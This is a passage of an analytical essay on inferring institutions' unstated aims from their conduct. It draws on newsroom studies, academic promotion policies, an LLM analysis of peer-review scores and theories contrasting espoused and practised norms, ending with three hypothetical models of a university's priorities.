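The two aims call for different placements when a dull story matters and a trivial one is popular, such as a change to pension rules on the same day as the divorce. The dataset that Spangher, Huang and colleagues compiled would help to find such cases, because it also includes 50,761 headlines labelled by whether they reached the BBC's most-read list. A researcher could train one model on the BBC's placements and another on its readers' choices, then look at the pairs on which the models disagree. If editors regularly put stories like the pension change on top, a wish for clicks that day cannot fully explain their choices. They might still be pursuing revenue,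 however, if a reputation for seriousness attracts subscribers. If they put stories like the divorce on top, they may have wanted clicks or thought the stories were important.

Changes to a page during the day would provide further evidence. Suppose editors put the pension story at the top in the morning and move it down by evening, although nothing about the story has changed. If they do this mainly with stories that few people have read, they are probably responding to traffic. The snapshots in *NewsHomepages* can show the movement, but someone would have to add the newsroom's audience figures.

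A change of owner is also useful to study, since Breed found that the publisher had much of the control over policy. *Measuring Organizational Influence on Digital News* (2026) combines monthly records of front pages from 2018 to 2024 with records of acquisitions, mergers and 451 announced job cuts. If an outlet's priorities changed soon after its owner did, while similar outlets stayed the same, that would be evidence of a policy beyond shared news values. The evidence would not be conclusive, because a new owner may also cut staff, and a smaller newsroom may rely more on agency stories for reasons unrelated to policy.

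Some apparent editorial priorities do not come from editors. Spangher, Huang and colleagues also studied which company press releases news outlets covered. Financial outlets seemed to prefer releases full of percentages, even after the researchers controlled for topic. But several of those outlets published large amounts of automated or contributed material, and when the researchers kept only trustworthy editorial coverage, the preference disappeared. A model trained on the original data could have described this preference, and the description might have sounded plausible for a financial newsroom.

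### Choices of source and angle

Placement is one of the last decisions about a story. Earlier, a reporter decides what the story is about and whom to ask, and the finished article contains some evidence of both decisions. In *Explaining Mixtures of Sources in News Articles*, Spangher, Youn and colleagues (2024) try to infer the reporter's plan from the article. They assume that a reporter chooses sources to fill certain categories, and look for the set of categories that best explains the mix of sources in a particular story.

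The mix of sources differs between sections of a newspaper. Government sources make up half of those on the front page, while corporate sources make up 51% of those in the business section. This might reflect a belief that officials and companies know most about these subjects, or it might mean only that they respond when reporters call. A news article doesn't list the people who declined to talk or whom the reporter never thought to call. In Breed's interviews, reporters who disliked their paper's policy could work around it by choosing whom to interview and which quotations to use, so the sources in a story may reflect the reporter's purpose more than the paper's.

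The researchers also obtained a journalist's account of searching court papers, looking for earlier stories, calling police and fire officials, and finding families to interview. A model can learn far more about the journalist's plan from this account than from the finished article, but newsrooms seldom publish such accounts.

Articles sometimes say why a source is worth quoting, for instance by mentioning that she saw the accident. *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing* (2025) found that models missed some sourced statements in news stories and had even more trouble spotting these justifications. Newer models may do better, but the finding still matters for anyone studying newsrooms with annotations from older models, because the justifications are the part of the text closest to the reporter's reasons.

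Researchers can also ask a model to plan a story and compare its plan with what journalists did. *Do LLMs Plan Like Human Writers?* (Spangher, Peng and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for coverage of press releases and found that the models' suggested angles and sources were significantly less creative than the journalists'. A model that has learned what reporters usually do will tend to suggest the same. If a newsroom's unwritten purpose is to find what its competitors have missed, a good imitation of its average story will not serve that purpose.

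### Testing news judgement in a newsroom

In *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025) explicitly told five OpenAI models to judge possible stories about the use of AI in newsrooms by timeliness, impact, controversy and general appeal. The models rated each story from 1 to 5. Three of the researchers had rated 75 examples themselves, and the models came within one point of their average rating 72% to 92% of the time. The researchers consider this good enough for a first filter.

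This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the average human ratings varied little. Giving every example the same middling score would have produced smaller squared errors than any of the five models did. The models showed only a moderate tendency to give higher scores to the examples that people preferred. The human raters also agreed poorly with one another, so there was no clear shared standard for the models to match.

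For a week, one model then searched for stories on behalf of a reporter who covered the subject. The reporter rated a sample of 20. The model's average rating was close to the reporter's (3.27 against 3.47), but their individual ratings were within one point of each other on only 47% of the stories. The model favored vague descriptions of new technology, while the reporter wanted named sources, concrete cases and details of how newsrooms were using the tools. The model still found three strong leads that were new to the reporter.

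The models in this test are no longer current, and a stronger one might do better with the same prompt. But the prompt did not say that a lead must contain something specific enough to report on. The reporter could explain this requirement after seeing the model's mistakes, but may have thought it too obvious to mention before. A newsroom that gives a model only the standard news values will probably leave out other requirements like it.

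When people agree on a written standard, models can apply it fairly well. *NewsBench* (2026) introduces editorial standards that experts could apply consistently. An AI judge closely matched the experts' verdicts on whether articles were neutral, and did reasonably well at judging political lean, with an F1 score of 79. Such a judge could measure the slant of thousands of a newspaper's articles and so help reveal a policy the newspaper denies having.

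It would still miss the stories the paper left out. To find those, a researcher would have to compare several papers' coverage of the same events. Some of the reporters Breed studied used the same comparison to press their editors. When their paper would not feature a story, they passed it to a friend at another paper or a wire service, then told their editor it had become too big to ignore.

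## Universities: what peer reviewers reward but do not say

The reporters Breed interviewed learned their paper's policy without anyone explaining it, and academics learn much of what universities expect of them the same way. Educators call these untaught expectations the hidden curriculum. Philip Jackson coined the phrase in a 1968 book about school classrooms, and Benson Snyder, a psychiatrist and dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, soon applied it to university life. Many students could not finish the work their teachers assigned, so they learned which parts they could neglect. Snyder thought neither the staff nor the students wanted this. An institution can therefore teach a lesson consistently without having it as a purpose.

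Barham and Wood (2021), in *Teaching the Hidden Curriculum in Political Science*, describe academia's hidden curriculum as a mixture of informal norms, expectations and skills. *The Hidden Graduate School Curriculum* (2017), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, notes that graduate students learn to associate prestige with research rather than teaching, since a promising researcher is more likely than a promising teacher to get tenure, a permanent post.

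People can teach much of this once they decide to. Barham and Wood were concerned that informal networks pass the knowledge on unequally, so they piloted formal instruction in their own department. *Demystifying the ‘hidden curriculum’ for minoritized graduate students* describes a symposium at Johns Hopkins University with a similar aim. Insiders can therefore articulate much of the hidden curriculum, but leave it unwritten because they find it obvious or awkward. Guides for newcomers also put it into text that a language model can learn from, but they describe academic life in general.

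### What promotion policies give away

A university can praise research, teaching and public service in its mission statement without ranking them, but its promotion policy has to be more specific because candidates need to know what to do. *How significant are the public dimensions of faculty work* (Alperin, Muñoz Nieves and colleagues, 2019) examined 864 documents about review, promotion and tenure from 129 American and Canadian universities to see what they mentioned and in what context.

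The universities may have valued the public less than their wording suggested. The word "public" appeared in the documents of 75% of them, but "service" occurred within 15 words of it 1,170 times, compared with 668 times for "research". Service is usually the part of an academic's work that counts least towards promotion. The word "community" appeared in the documents of 87% of the universities, but it generally meant other academics.

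Some departments stated the ranking explicitly. Economists at the University of Utah called service "of secondary importance", and the psychology department at the University of Guelph normally counted articles in popular magazines as service to the community. At least 90% of each type of university mentioned conventional outputs such as journal articles, books and grants. Only 5% mentioned open access, which lets the public read research for free, and most of those mentions were warnings. A model could infer from these documents that writing for other academics matters more than writing for the public, even at a university whose mission statement implies the opposite.

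Counting mentions would not be enough to infer what universities value, however. Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, studied 532 policies on promotion to full professor, covering 121 countries. They estimate that 97% of policies assess research outputs and 93% assess teaching. These percentages are close, but the earlier studies that Alperin and colleagues review found that teaching typically counts for less than research. In Lim and colleagues' sample, 72% of policies included detailed forms with points systems. The points available for a grant and for a well-taught course would be better evidence of a university's priorities, although a committee can still award them generously or sparingly.

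The priorities may also be the government's rather than the university's, since government agencies issued 218 of the 532 policies. In the Global North, 89% of universities' own policies used qualitative measures of research, such as its effect on society, compared with 34% of national policies. Where the state sets the criteria, a model that reads them will learn more about the government's aims than the university's.

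### Twenty reasons for a better score

Promotion committees rely on publications, and peer reviewers help decide which papers get published. Reviewers state their norms in their comments, but comparing their scores with the papers may reveal different ones.

In *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used language models to look for qualities that reviewers reward but do not mention. They collected 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences, mostly in computer science, along with the reviewers' scores and comments. GPT-4o summarised each paper's background, main idea, methods, results and impact. They then paired papers from the same conference whose scores differed by more than one standard deviation of that conference's scores. This gave more than 14 million pairs, of which they used 5,000 for the main experiment.

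OpenAI's o3-mini read 50 pairs of papers and proposed five reasons why one paper in a pair had scored higher than the other. For every pair, a model then judged three times whether the better-scored paper was better in each of these respects, and the researchers weighted its answers by its stated confidence. If none of the reasons favoured the better-scored paper, the pair counted as unexplained. The model read 50 of the unexplained pairs, proposed five new reasons, and tested those on all the pairs. After four rounds, it had 20 reasons, and at least one of them applied to 97% of pairs.

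The researchers also asked o3-mini what makes a paper seem stronger without showing it any papers. They collected 250 lists of 20 reasons and counted how often each of the reasons from the main experiment appeared. Finally, GPT-4o recorded which reasons the human reviewers had mentioned. The table shows the five reasons that rose most from the model's lists to its judgements of pairs, the five that fell most, and one other.

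| Weakness of the lower-scored paper | Lists made without papers (%) | Pairs explained (%) | Reviewers' comments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few links to neighbouring fields | 6 | 77 | 1 |
| Requires dense background knowledge | 2 | 59 | 7 |
| Little on social and ethical aspects | 18 | 55 | 2 |
| Presentation too complicated | 14 | 50 | 45 |
| Unclear place in the literature | 30 | 65 | 50 |
| Not theoretically rigorous | 92 | 18 | 57 |
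| Too few tests of robustness | 84 | 28 | 53 |
| Theory and practical impact out of balance | 68 | 20 | 60 |
| Over-engineered design | 50 | 2 | 74 |
| Missing implementation details | 44 | 18 | 5 |
| Training techniques weakly motivated | 30 | 62 | 82 |

Bao and colleagues describe this as a shift from rigour to storytelling and context. The five reasons that rose most explained an average of 15% of pairs each before the model had seen the papers and 61% afterwards. For the five that fell most, the average dropped from 68% to 17%. In the reviewers' comments, the averages were 21% for the first group and 50% for the second.

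Across all 20 reasons, reviewers tended to mention those the model listed without seeing papers (a correlation of 0.49), but not those that explained the most pairs (−0.14). What reviewers praised or criticised accounted for only 6% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.06). Bao and colleagues conclude that reviewers reward papers for telling a good story but avoid saying so, probably because academics are expected to care about rigour.

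If this is right, a model has inferred an awkward standard from decisions and described it in terms that the people who apply it could recognise. Inverse reinforcement learning cannot do this without further assumptions.

### Whether the reasons explain the scores

The 97% coverage is much weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose the model had only five reasons, all unrelated to the scores, and tossed a coin to decide whether the better-scored paper was superior in each respect. At least one reason would still favour that paper in 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, of pairs. With 20 reasons, the share would be even higher. Bao and colleagues found that the same 20 reasons covered more than 95% of another 5,000 pairs, but coin tosses would also cover that many.

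The rates for individual reasons are more informative. The model judged the better-scored paper to have stronger links to neighbouring fields in 77% of pairs, although the evaluation prompt did not identify which paper that was. This suggests a real association between those links and the scores. It might still reflect a general impression, since a model that rates one paper higher overall may also rate it higher in any respect that is too vague to check. As a control, the researchers could add a few reasons that almost certainly do not affect scores and measure how often the model rates the better-scored paper higher on those.

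The low figure for rigour is harder to interpret, because it could mean that reviewers prefer less rigorous papers, that most pairs are about equally rigorous, or that the model cannot detect differences in rigour. Bao and colleagues do not report how often the model rated the lower-scored paper as more rigorous, which one would need to know to choose between these explanations. If it did so in only 5% of pairs, then the 18% in which it rated the higher-scored paper as more rigorous would be good evidence that reviewers reward rigour.

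There is some reason to think that the model could not judge rigour from a summary. It was less confident and less consistent when it judged the reasons from the early rounds, which included rigour, than those from later rounds. A summary can state that a paper proves a theorem, but checking whether the proof is sound requires reading the proof. The summary does have separate parts for the paper's background and intended impact.

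Bao and colleagues checked the summaries by having models read the full papers, and 89% of 1,000 judgements stayed the same. This makes it less likely that the summaries caused the result. However, a model that can't detect a flawed proof in the full paper would give the same answer both times. A better check would use papers in which experts had found or planted errors.

The comparison with the model's lists has a different problem. Bao and colleagues call the frequency of a reason in those lists the model's prior, and the share of pairs it explains the posterior. In Bayes' rule, a prior and a posterior are probabilities of the same thing before and after seeing evidence. Here, one measures how often the model lists a reason and the other how often the reason applies, so a difference between them doesn't show that the model updated on evidence. In the same way, a doctor asked to list causes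 of chest pain will nearly always include a heart attack, although most patients with chest pain are not having one.

The search also favoured this kind of shift, because in each round the model had to propose reasons that differed from all the earlier ones. By the fourth round it had used up many of the obvious ones. The reasons from the first round explained 13% of pairs on average, and those from the last explained 63%. The late reasons may be the hidden standards the researchers were looking for, or they may simply be the ones a model is most likely to answer yes to.

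### What the reviewers left out

Reviewers mentioned two of the five rising reasons, complicated presentation and an unclear place in the literature, about half the time. They hardly mentioned the other three, which concern links to other fields, background knowledge and social or ethical discussion, and this brought the average for all five down to 21%. A reviewer who complains that a paper is confusing and ignores related work is openly applying a standard of storytelling and context, so the evidence for an unspoken standard rests mainly on the three reasons that reviewers hardly mentioned.

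Some technical standards also explained many pairs, so "from rigour to storytelling" is too simple a description of these results. Weakly motivated training techniques applied to 62% of pairs and came up in 82% of comments, more than any other reason. Unrealistic theoretical assumptions applied to 58% of pairs and came up in 61% of comments.

The correlations are also imprecise, because each rests on only 20 reasons. Standard 95% intervals run from about 0.06 to 0.77 for the first and from −0.55 to 0.32 for the second, so the true values might not differ much. Without the reason about neighbouring fields, the second correlation would be −0.02. Bao and colleagues found the same pattern with models from DeepSeek, Google and Mistral, for which the first correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.65 and the second from −0.22 to −0.16. But these models learned from similar text, as the researchers acknowledge,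 and judged reviews from the same conferences. Their agreement shows that the result does not depend on one company's model, but not that the models are right about reviewers.

Bao and colleagues rely heavily on the R² of 0.06. They argue that if the 20 reasons account for nearly all the variation in scores, and reviewers' stated opinions account for very little, the rest must be unstated. This mistakes the 97% coverage for a share of variation. The low R² also has more ordinary explanations. GPT-4o recorded each opinion only as praise, criticism or no mention, so a fatal error in a proof counted the same as a minor quibble about one. Its labels matched the majority verdict of three master's students only 70% of the time, so some were wrong or at least debatable. Reviewers may also disagree with one another, or care about things that are not among the 20 reasons.

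Papers scored higher when reviewers praised their rigour, novelty, fair benchmarks, substantial contribution or good balance between theory and practice. Praise for any of the five rising reasons had no detectable relation to the score, but reviewers mentioned three of them too rarely for this to mean much.

Even if papers with links to other fields reliably scored higher, that would not show that reviewers reward those links. Experienced researchers may write papers that are both sounder and better connected, and reviewers could be responding only to the soundness. They would then have no reason to mention the connections. Bao and colleagues cite earlier research in which social science reviewers emphasized a study's framing more than its methods. This makes their explanation more plausible, but most of their own data come from a field with different habits.

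An experiment could reveal more about what reviewers reward than further analysis of old reviews. Researchers could write two versions of a paper, with the same methods and results but different framing, and assign them to reviewers at random. If reviewers scored the version with the better story higher but commented only on rigour, that would be strong evidence of an unspoken standard.

### Framing and gaming

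*Advancing science by designing for surprise* (Evans, Petroff and King, 2026) describes a similar pair of papers in a thought experiment. Two students write dissertations with the same data and findings. One writes cautiously for a subfield that already expects the results, while the other writes for an audience that the results will surprise. Evans, who also worked on the study with Bao, and his co-authors argue that the second dissertation is more valuable because more people will learn from it. They add that the evidence has to be strong enough to support the surprise.

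On this view, a reviewer who rewards good framing may be serving the purpose of research. The fact that a rewarded standard is unwritten does not show whether it is a purpose or a corruption of one. Evans and colleagues also believe that peer review currently favours unsurprising papers, because reviewers come from the author's own field and defer to its established ideas. This is hard to reconcile with a hidden preference for links to other fields, unless reviewers like such links only when they do not challenge those ideas.

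Some people would object to publishing these standards because authors could then game them. Bao and colleagues reply that secrecy protects those who already know the rules. Researchers at elite institutions tend to know how to frame a paper for Western academics, while others have to work it out. Bao and colleagues add that if authors do exploit a published standard, this proves that the standard needs correcting.

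Their point about fairness is a good one, and it is also why Barham and Wood wanted to teach the hidden curriculum. But authors can game good standards as well as bad ones. Links to other fields may be a useful sign of a paper's value as long as authors include them only when they matter. Once everyone knows that reviewers look for these links, authors can add a paragraph on cognitive science to any paper, and the links stop being a useful sign. A conference that published its unwritten standards would also need to ask reviewers for evidence that is harder to fake, such as whether the other field's methods changed the results.

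### From reviewers to universities

Conference reviewers come from many institutions, and nobody asks them to consider what a university is for. Their standards still affect universities, because promotion committees use publications to judge candidates. Suppose a university promotes anyone with ten papers at leading conferences. If reviewers favour papers with a good story, the university will promote good storytellers, even though nobody there decided to. In Perrow's terms, publishing at those conferences is one of the university's operative goals, but the preference for stories comes from the reviewers.

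A model trained on peer reviews could therefore describe what helps an academic's career across many universities. It would learn little about how universities differ, and nothing about how much any of them values teaching. To learn about teaching, it would need to compare promotion candidates with similar publications at the same university. If good and bad teachers won promotion equally often, teaching would appear to count for little there. The comparison would still miss people who left before applying because they saw that their teaching would not be enough.

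Close decisions would be the most useful to study, because a committee often reveals its priorities when two candidates are almost equally good and it can promote only one. Bao and colleagues instead chose pairs with large differences in score, partly because models judge those more consistently. The qualities that separate a strong paper from a weak one may not be what decides close cases.

### Choosing students

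Universities make their own admissions decisions, so those decisions are better evidence of their aims. Bao and colleagues suggest asking models to assess applicants' personal statements and explain their assessments, which might reveal unstated standards. This would work only if the models judged applicants roughly as a particular university does.

In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025), four small open models acted as admissions committee members at 60 named American colleges and decided whether to admit invented applicants. The applicants' profiles included details such as grades, test scores, type of school and eligibility for a low-income fee waiver. The prompt also indicated how selective the college was, but Mistral's model still admitted over 40% of applicants to colleges that accept fewer than 15%, and Meta's Llama rejected nearly everyone. For moderately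 selective colleges, Google's Gemma admitted 74% when the prompt gave only the approximate acceptance rate and 33% when it gave the exact one.

Even when the prompt gave only the approximate admission rate, the models favored applicants with a fee waiver, whose odds of admission were 1.9 to 5.9 times those of comparable applicants without one. Many colleges take hardship into account, but the models sometimes counted its absence against strong applicants, which goes beyond the usual guidelines. Asking for a short explanation changed some decisions and made Llama's admission rates plausible. The explanation may therefore describe a different decision from the one the model would have made if it had not been asked to explain.

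Larger models would probably follow the acceptance rates more closely. Their preferences could still come from general ideas about fairness rather than from the college named in the prompt. This experiment could not have distinguished between these explanations, because the applicants were invented and no college had decided whether to admit them.

Models have also been poor at imitating applicants. *Poor alignment and steerability of large language models* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2025) compared real admission essays with ones that models wrote for the same questions. The models' writing clearly differed from the applicants', and telling a model about an applicant's background did little to bring it closer. Neuroscience News' *AI Admissions Essays Align with Privileged Male Writing Patterns* reports another comparison by Alvero's team, of more than 150,000 real essays with over 25,000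 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which the models' style was closest to that of privileged men.

These studies give researchers reason not to substitute a model's standard for a good essay for the college's, although they concern writing rather than judgement. A model that writes unlike a teenager might still identify which essays a college would like. But if it rates essays in its own style more highly, it could favour applicants from wealthier families while citing only clarity and maturity. Researchers could then mistake this preference for one of the college's unwritten standards.

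A fairer test would give a model real applications to one college, hide some of the admissions decisions, and check whether it predicted the hidden decisions better than a model that had learned from other colleges' decisions. The model would need the whole application, because the essays would not show that a college quietly favoured the children of donors.

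## When an institution's words and its conduct disagree

A college that quietly favoured donors' children would probably still tell applicants that it chose on merit. A model given the college's brochures and admissions records would have conflicting evidence about the college's purpose, and would need a reason to rely on one source over the other.

A hypothetical university states in its mission statement that teaching is its most important work. Yet when a strong teacher and a strong researcher compete for one promotion, its committee chooses the researcher eight times out of ten. The university's professed norm is to put teaching first, but its revealed norm is to put research first. Anyone who builds a model to advise this university has to decide which norm the model should learn.

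### Why conduct might be the better guide

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how people learn in organisations, argued in 1974 that two kinds of theory lie behind what people say and do. An espoused theory is how people say they would behave when asked, while a theory-in-use is what actually governs their behaviour. infed's *Chris Argyris* quotes their comparison of a theory-in-use to the grammar of speech, which people follow without having to state it.

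In one of Argyris's examples, a management consultant said that if he disagreed with a client, he would explain how he understood the disagreement and then agree with the client on what data could resolve it. But a tape recording of such a disagreement showed him pressing his own view and dismissing the client's. He may not have been lying, because people are often unaware of their theory-in-use. Likewise, the members of the promotion committee might sincerely say that they weigh teaching heavily.

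Argyris reported that nearly everyone he studied tried to win, keep control and avoid embarrassment, although most people say they favour openness and shared control. As infed's article notes, Argyris and his associates did most of this research themselves, so the pattern has less independent support than one would expect from the number of studies.

A person can also have several theories-in-use. Gall, who applied the idea to teachers, pointed out that each of a teacher's tasks may depend on a different theory. A university's promotion committee may follow one theory while its lecturers follow another in the classroom, and both are part of the university's conduct.

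Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, argued that the purpose of a system is what it does, and that there is no point in claiming its purpose is something it constantly fails to do. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, defends a strong version of this maxim, in which we start by assuming that a system produces exactly what its designers built it to produce. Under this assumption, people who want better teaching at the imaginary university would look at the promotion rules instead of asking for more speeches about teaching.

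Beer was more cautious in his examples than in his slogan. He once waited a long time for car parts because the manufacturer kept moving its stock between repair shops. The company may have wanted to tie up as little money as possible in spare parts, but to Beer, as a customer, it was a system for not supplying them. He accepted that the observer attributes the purpose to the system, which is close to what Armstrong and Mindermann later proved about rewards. A system does many things at once, and the slogan does not specify which of them to count as its purpose.

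Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015), in *The value of corporate culture*, found that the values companies proclaim appear irrelevant to their performance, whereas companies whose employees see top managers as trustworthy and ethical perform better. For an earlier version, *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2013), they collected the values listed on the websites of the large American companies in the S&P 500. Innovation appeared on 80% of the sites and integrity on 70%. Advertised values had no detectable relation to profitability, the frequency of class-action lawsuits, or Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of its assets.

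A claim that so many companies make can't be very informative. If 70% of companies advertise integrity, learning that a particular company does so can multiply the probability that it has integrity by at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The increase is that large only if every company with integrity advertises it.

Guiso and colleagues used surveys from 679 firms, in which employees rated statements such as "Management's actions match its words" from 1 to 5. Among the publicly traded firms, those rated one standard deviation higher on integrity had, on average, a Tobin's q 0.19 standard deviations higher. Because contented employees may rate everything highly, the researchers controlled for answers about whether the workplace was physically safe, which has little to do with integrity. The relation remained, though they acknowledge that it does not prove causation.

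These results are weaker evidence for relying on conduct than they first seem. A company can sincerely pursue integrity without earning more, so a value that does not predict profits may still be a real aim. More relevantly, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), a preliminary draft, reports that advertised values did not correlate with those that employees, or even managers, shared. The survey did not record conduct directly either. Employees judging whether managers' actions match their words have to use those words as the standard. Companies that advertised integrity did have more satisfied customers, the one exception to the general result.

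### Why a failure is not a purpose

In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander argued against Beer's maxim on Astral Codex Ten with counterexamples. A cancer hospital may cure only two-thirds of its patients because cancer is hard to cure, but its purpose is to cure as many as it can. New York's buses emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide as a side effect of carrying passengers. The Ukrainian army has spent years in a stalemate because both it and the opposing army are trying to win. Alexander adds that if results determined purposes, one army in every war with a winner and a loser would have had the purpose of losing.

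The committee's choices could have similar explanations. Its members may care about teaching but have no reliable way to compare two teachers, whereas anyone can count publications. Or the university may be competing for grants with rivals that hire researchers, and fear losing its funding if it alone favored teachers. In either case, the promotions would reflect the committee's constraints as well as its aims.

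Conduct can also drift away from an aim without anyone deciding to abandon it. *Social Structure and Anomie* (Merton, 1938) describes groups in which activities that began as means become ends in themselves, which Merton later called the displacement of goals. Suppose the university first asked candidates for publications because it thought active researchers would teach up-to-date material. Decades later, the committee members are people who were themselves promoted for publishing, and nobody remembers the original reason. The committee now strongly prefers research in its promotions, though nobody ever chose research over teaching. The Ravenswood policy had a similar history if staff first stayed indoors to protect their patients and later did so because it was the policy.

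It is hard to say when a substitute goal becomes the institution's real one. One test would be to remind the committee why the university began counting papers. Members who then wanted to change the count would still hold the older aim, at least to some extent. If they defended the count for its own sake, it would be more accurate to say the aim had changed.

In a follow-up on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), Alexander discussed a weaker version of Beer's maxim that many of his readers had defended. They argued that when a system consistently fails at its stated purpose and people leave it as it is, one should consider whether it is succeeding at a more important hidden purpose. Alexander agreed that this is worth considering, though he still disliked the slogan.

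This version is much more useful because it focuses on how an institution responds to its failures. But people may leave a failure alone because they do not know about it or cannot afford to correct it. Kerr's insurance company measured accuracy by counting complaints, so it was unlikely to notice when it overpaid. An observer therefore needs evidence that the people in charge knew about the failure and had a workable alternative. Suppose the university's president learned that good teachers were losing promotions, and that the committee could assess teaching well at little cost. If the committee had still not tried this ten years later, it would be hard to keep believing that teaching came first. If it had adopted the new assessment within a year, its earlier choices would look more like the hospital's failure to cure some patients.

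Words also deserve some weight because they can change conduct. Guiso and colleagues consider a firm that wants impeccable customer service. No contract can specify this fully, and small lapses are hard to prove. But if the firm declares service a value, employees know not to trade it against this month's profit, and they can shun a colleague who does. A lecturer at the imaginary university can quote the mission statement to the promotion committee even if the president never meant it seriously. A model that dismissed the statement as empty would give the lecturer's argument no weight.

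### Words and conduct meant for outsiders

An institution may also write documents for reasons that have little to do with describing its aims. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many organisations adopt departments, policies and stated goals because society expects them to. Meeting these expectations makes an organisation legitimate, which brings it money and protects it from criticism, whether or not its work improves. For example, an unenforced No Smoking sign still helps an employer avoid a charge of negligence, and economic forecasts can reassure investors even if no one reads them.

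The expected structure often suits the actual work badly. Organisations cope by keeping the structure for show and letting staff work out among themselves what to do, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They leave goals vague and avoid inspections that would expose the gap between structure and work. They also replace results with categories that are easier to satisfy: "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." On this account, hospitals try to ignore information about cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement. The missing data are often what a model would need to check an institution's words against its results.

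Decoupling need not be cynical. Meyer and Rowan insist that the good faith it depends on is not fraudulent, and that committed staff make things work behind the scenes. At the imaginary university, lecturers might teach very well even though no office checks. The mission statement and the promotion record would then contain little evidence that good teaching is an aim, even though it guides most of the university's daily work.

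If universities write mission statements partly to satisfy outsiders, the statements should resemble one another. Boxenbaum explains in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that the more organisations conform to an expectation, the more firmly established it becomes and the more alike they grow. *Mission statements of universities worldwide* (2018) analysed 248 statements and found that overall they emphasised society and students. University mission statements also tend to follow a similar sequence of six rhetorical steps. They differ in some ways, however. For example, Oxford deliberately refers to innovation, while Harvard keeps to its traditional mission.

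A mission statement that puts students first mainly shows that its writers know what a university's mission statement should contain. A model would learn more from what is unusual in it, such as a promise that few other universities make or the absence of one that nearly all of them do. Common promises are not necessarily empty, however, since most hospitals would write that they exist to treat the sick and most of them would mean it.

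Automated measurement can make professed norms look like practiced ones. *Set in Stone* studies corporate culture using scores that a machine learning method extracts from transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. The scores are based on language about innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork, the same five values that stand out in the website counts by Guiso and colleagues. A high score might mean that a company's managers act on these values, or that they know investors like to hear about them.

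Institutions also act for an audience, so looking at their conduct does not remove this problem. Meyer and Rowan observe that a university that hires a Nobel Prize winner may gain research grants, brighter students and a better reputation, but gets less teaching for its money. A model might infer from the appointment that the university cares deeply about discovery when it mainly wanted prestige. The appointment is still better evidence than a sentence on a website, because it is expensive. It shows that the university strongly wants something the laureate brings, but does not show what that is.

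### Standards that come from the work

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre offers a way to judge both the mission statement and the promotions. In *After Virtue* (1981), he defines practices as complex, cooperative activities with their own standards of excellence, such as chess, physics and medicine. Each practice has internal goods, which people can gain only by taking part in it or something very similar, and which only people with experience of it can properly recognise. Money, power and status are external goods, because there are always other ways to get them.

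MacIntyre illustrates the difference with a child who learns chess in return for sweets. As long as the child plays only for the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. Once he comes to value the analytical skill and imagination that chess demands, cheating would defeat his own purpose.

MacIntyre distinguishes institutions, such as universities, hospitals and chess clubs, from the practices they support. A practice can't survive for long without an institution, but the institution has to acquire money and status and distribute them as rewards, so it is always liable to corrupt the practice. Promotions are one of the main ways a university distributes these rewards. A model that infers the university's purpose from promotions therefore relies on the part of its conduct where, in MacIntyre's view, corruption is most likely.

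This does not settle the matter in favour of teaching. MacIntyre later told the philosopher Joseph Dunne that teaching is a set of skills that serve practices such as physics or history, not a practice in its own right. Dunne disagreed. If MacIntyre is right, a physicist who does research and a physicist who teaches both serve physics, and the committee has to decide which serves it better. A researcher with a long list of trivial papers might do less for the subject than a good teacher or a researcher with one important result. Practitioners can also be mistaken about their own practice. Peer reviewers are experienced researchers, yet they may reward a good story over rigour.

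*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, makes the related argument that an AI system should follow the normative standards appropriate to its social role, rather than try to satisfy the preferences of a user or of everyone combined. Preferences are still useful evidence of people's values, but they also reflect context, habit and what people have learned to put up with.

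The paper distinguishes preferences about what is best overall from judgements of whether something is good of its kind. People who rate a chatbot's answers are usually doing the second, because they are asked whether an answer is helpful or truthful, not whether they personally want it. A promotion is an overall decision, in which budgets and rivalries may matter as much as merit. A lecturer's verdict on a colleague's seminar judges it as a seminar, so a model can learn more about good teaching from it than from a promotion.

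Someone still has to decide which standards a role carries. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate them or, where that is impractical, to use standards that these people would agree on. They warn against simply counting votes, because most raters may overlook a harm that falls on a minority. They suggest sometimes giving more weight to those most affected. At the university, that would mean listening to students, who suffer from bad lectures but may have no vote on promotions.

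It is risky to have a language model work out what people would hypothetically agree to. The model could present its prior about universities in general as the result of an imaginary negotiation, and nobody at this university would have had the chance to object. A standard that people ought to accept is also different from an aim that already guides their work. If students and staff would agree that teaching should come first, that is a good reason to change the promotion rules, but not evidence that teaching has been the university's aim all along.

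### One university, three models

Suppose developers build three models for the imaginary university. They train one on its mission statements, policies and speeches, and another on twenty years of promotions. For the third, they ask experienced teachers to watch one another's classes, compare candidates, give reasons and discuss their disagreements before reaching a verdict. The developers then test all three models on two candidates, a superb teacher with modest research and a leading researcher whose students learn little.

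| Trained on | Conclusion about the university | Candidate favoured | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Teaching comes first | The teacher | Treating a conventional promise as a real priority |
| Promotions | Research comes first | The researcher | Treating a habit or a limit on what the committee can measure as an aim |
| Teachers' considered judgements | Good work leaves students able to think for themselves in the subject | Probably the teacher | Treating the teachers' ideals as the university's aims |

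The best model depends on who is asking. A young lecturer who wants to know how to win promotion needs the model trained on promotions, and relying on the one trained on documents could damage her career. The committee, however, is deciding whom it should promote, and an accurate forecast of its decision gives it no reason to make that decision.

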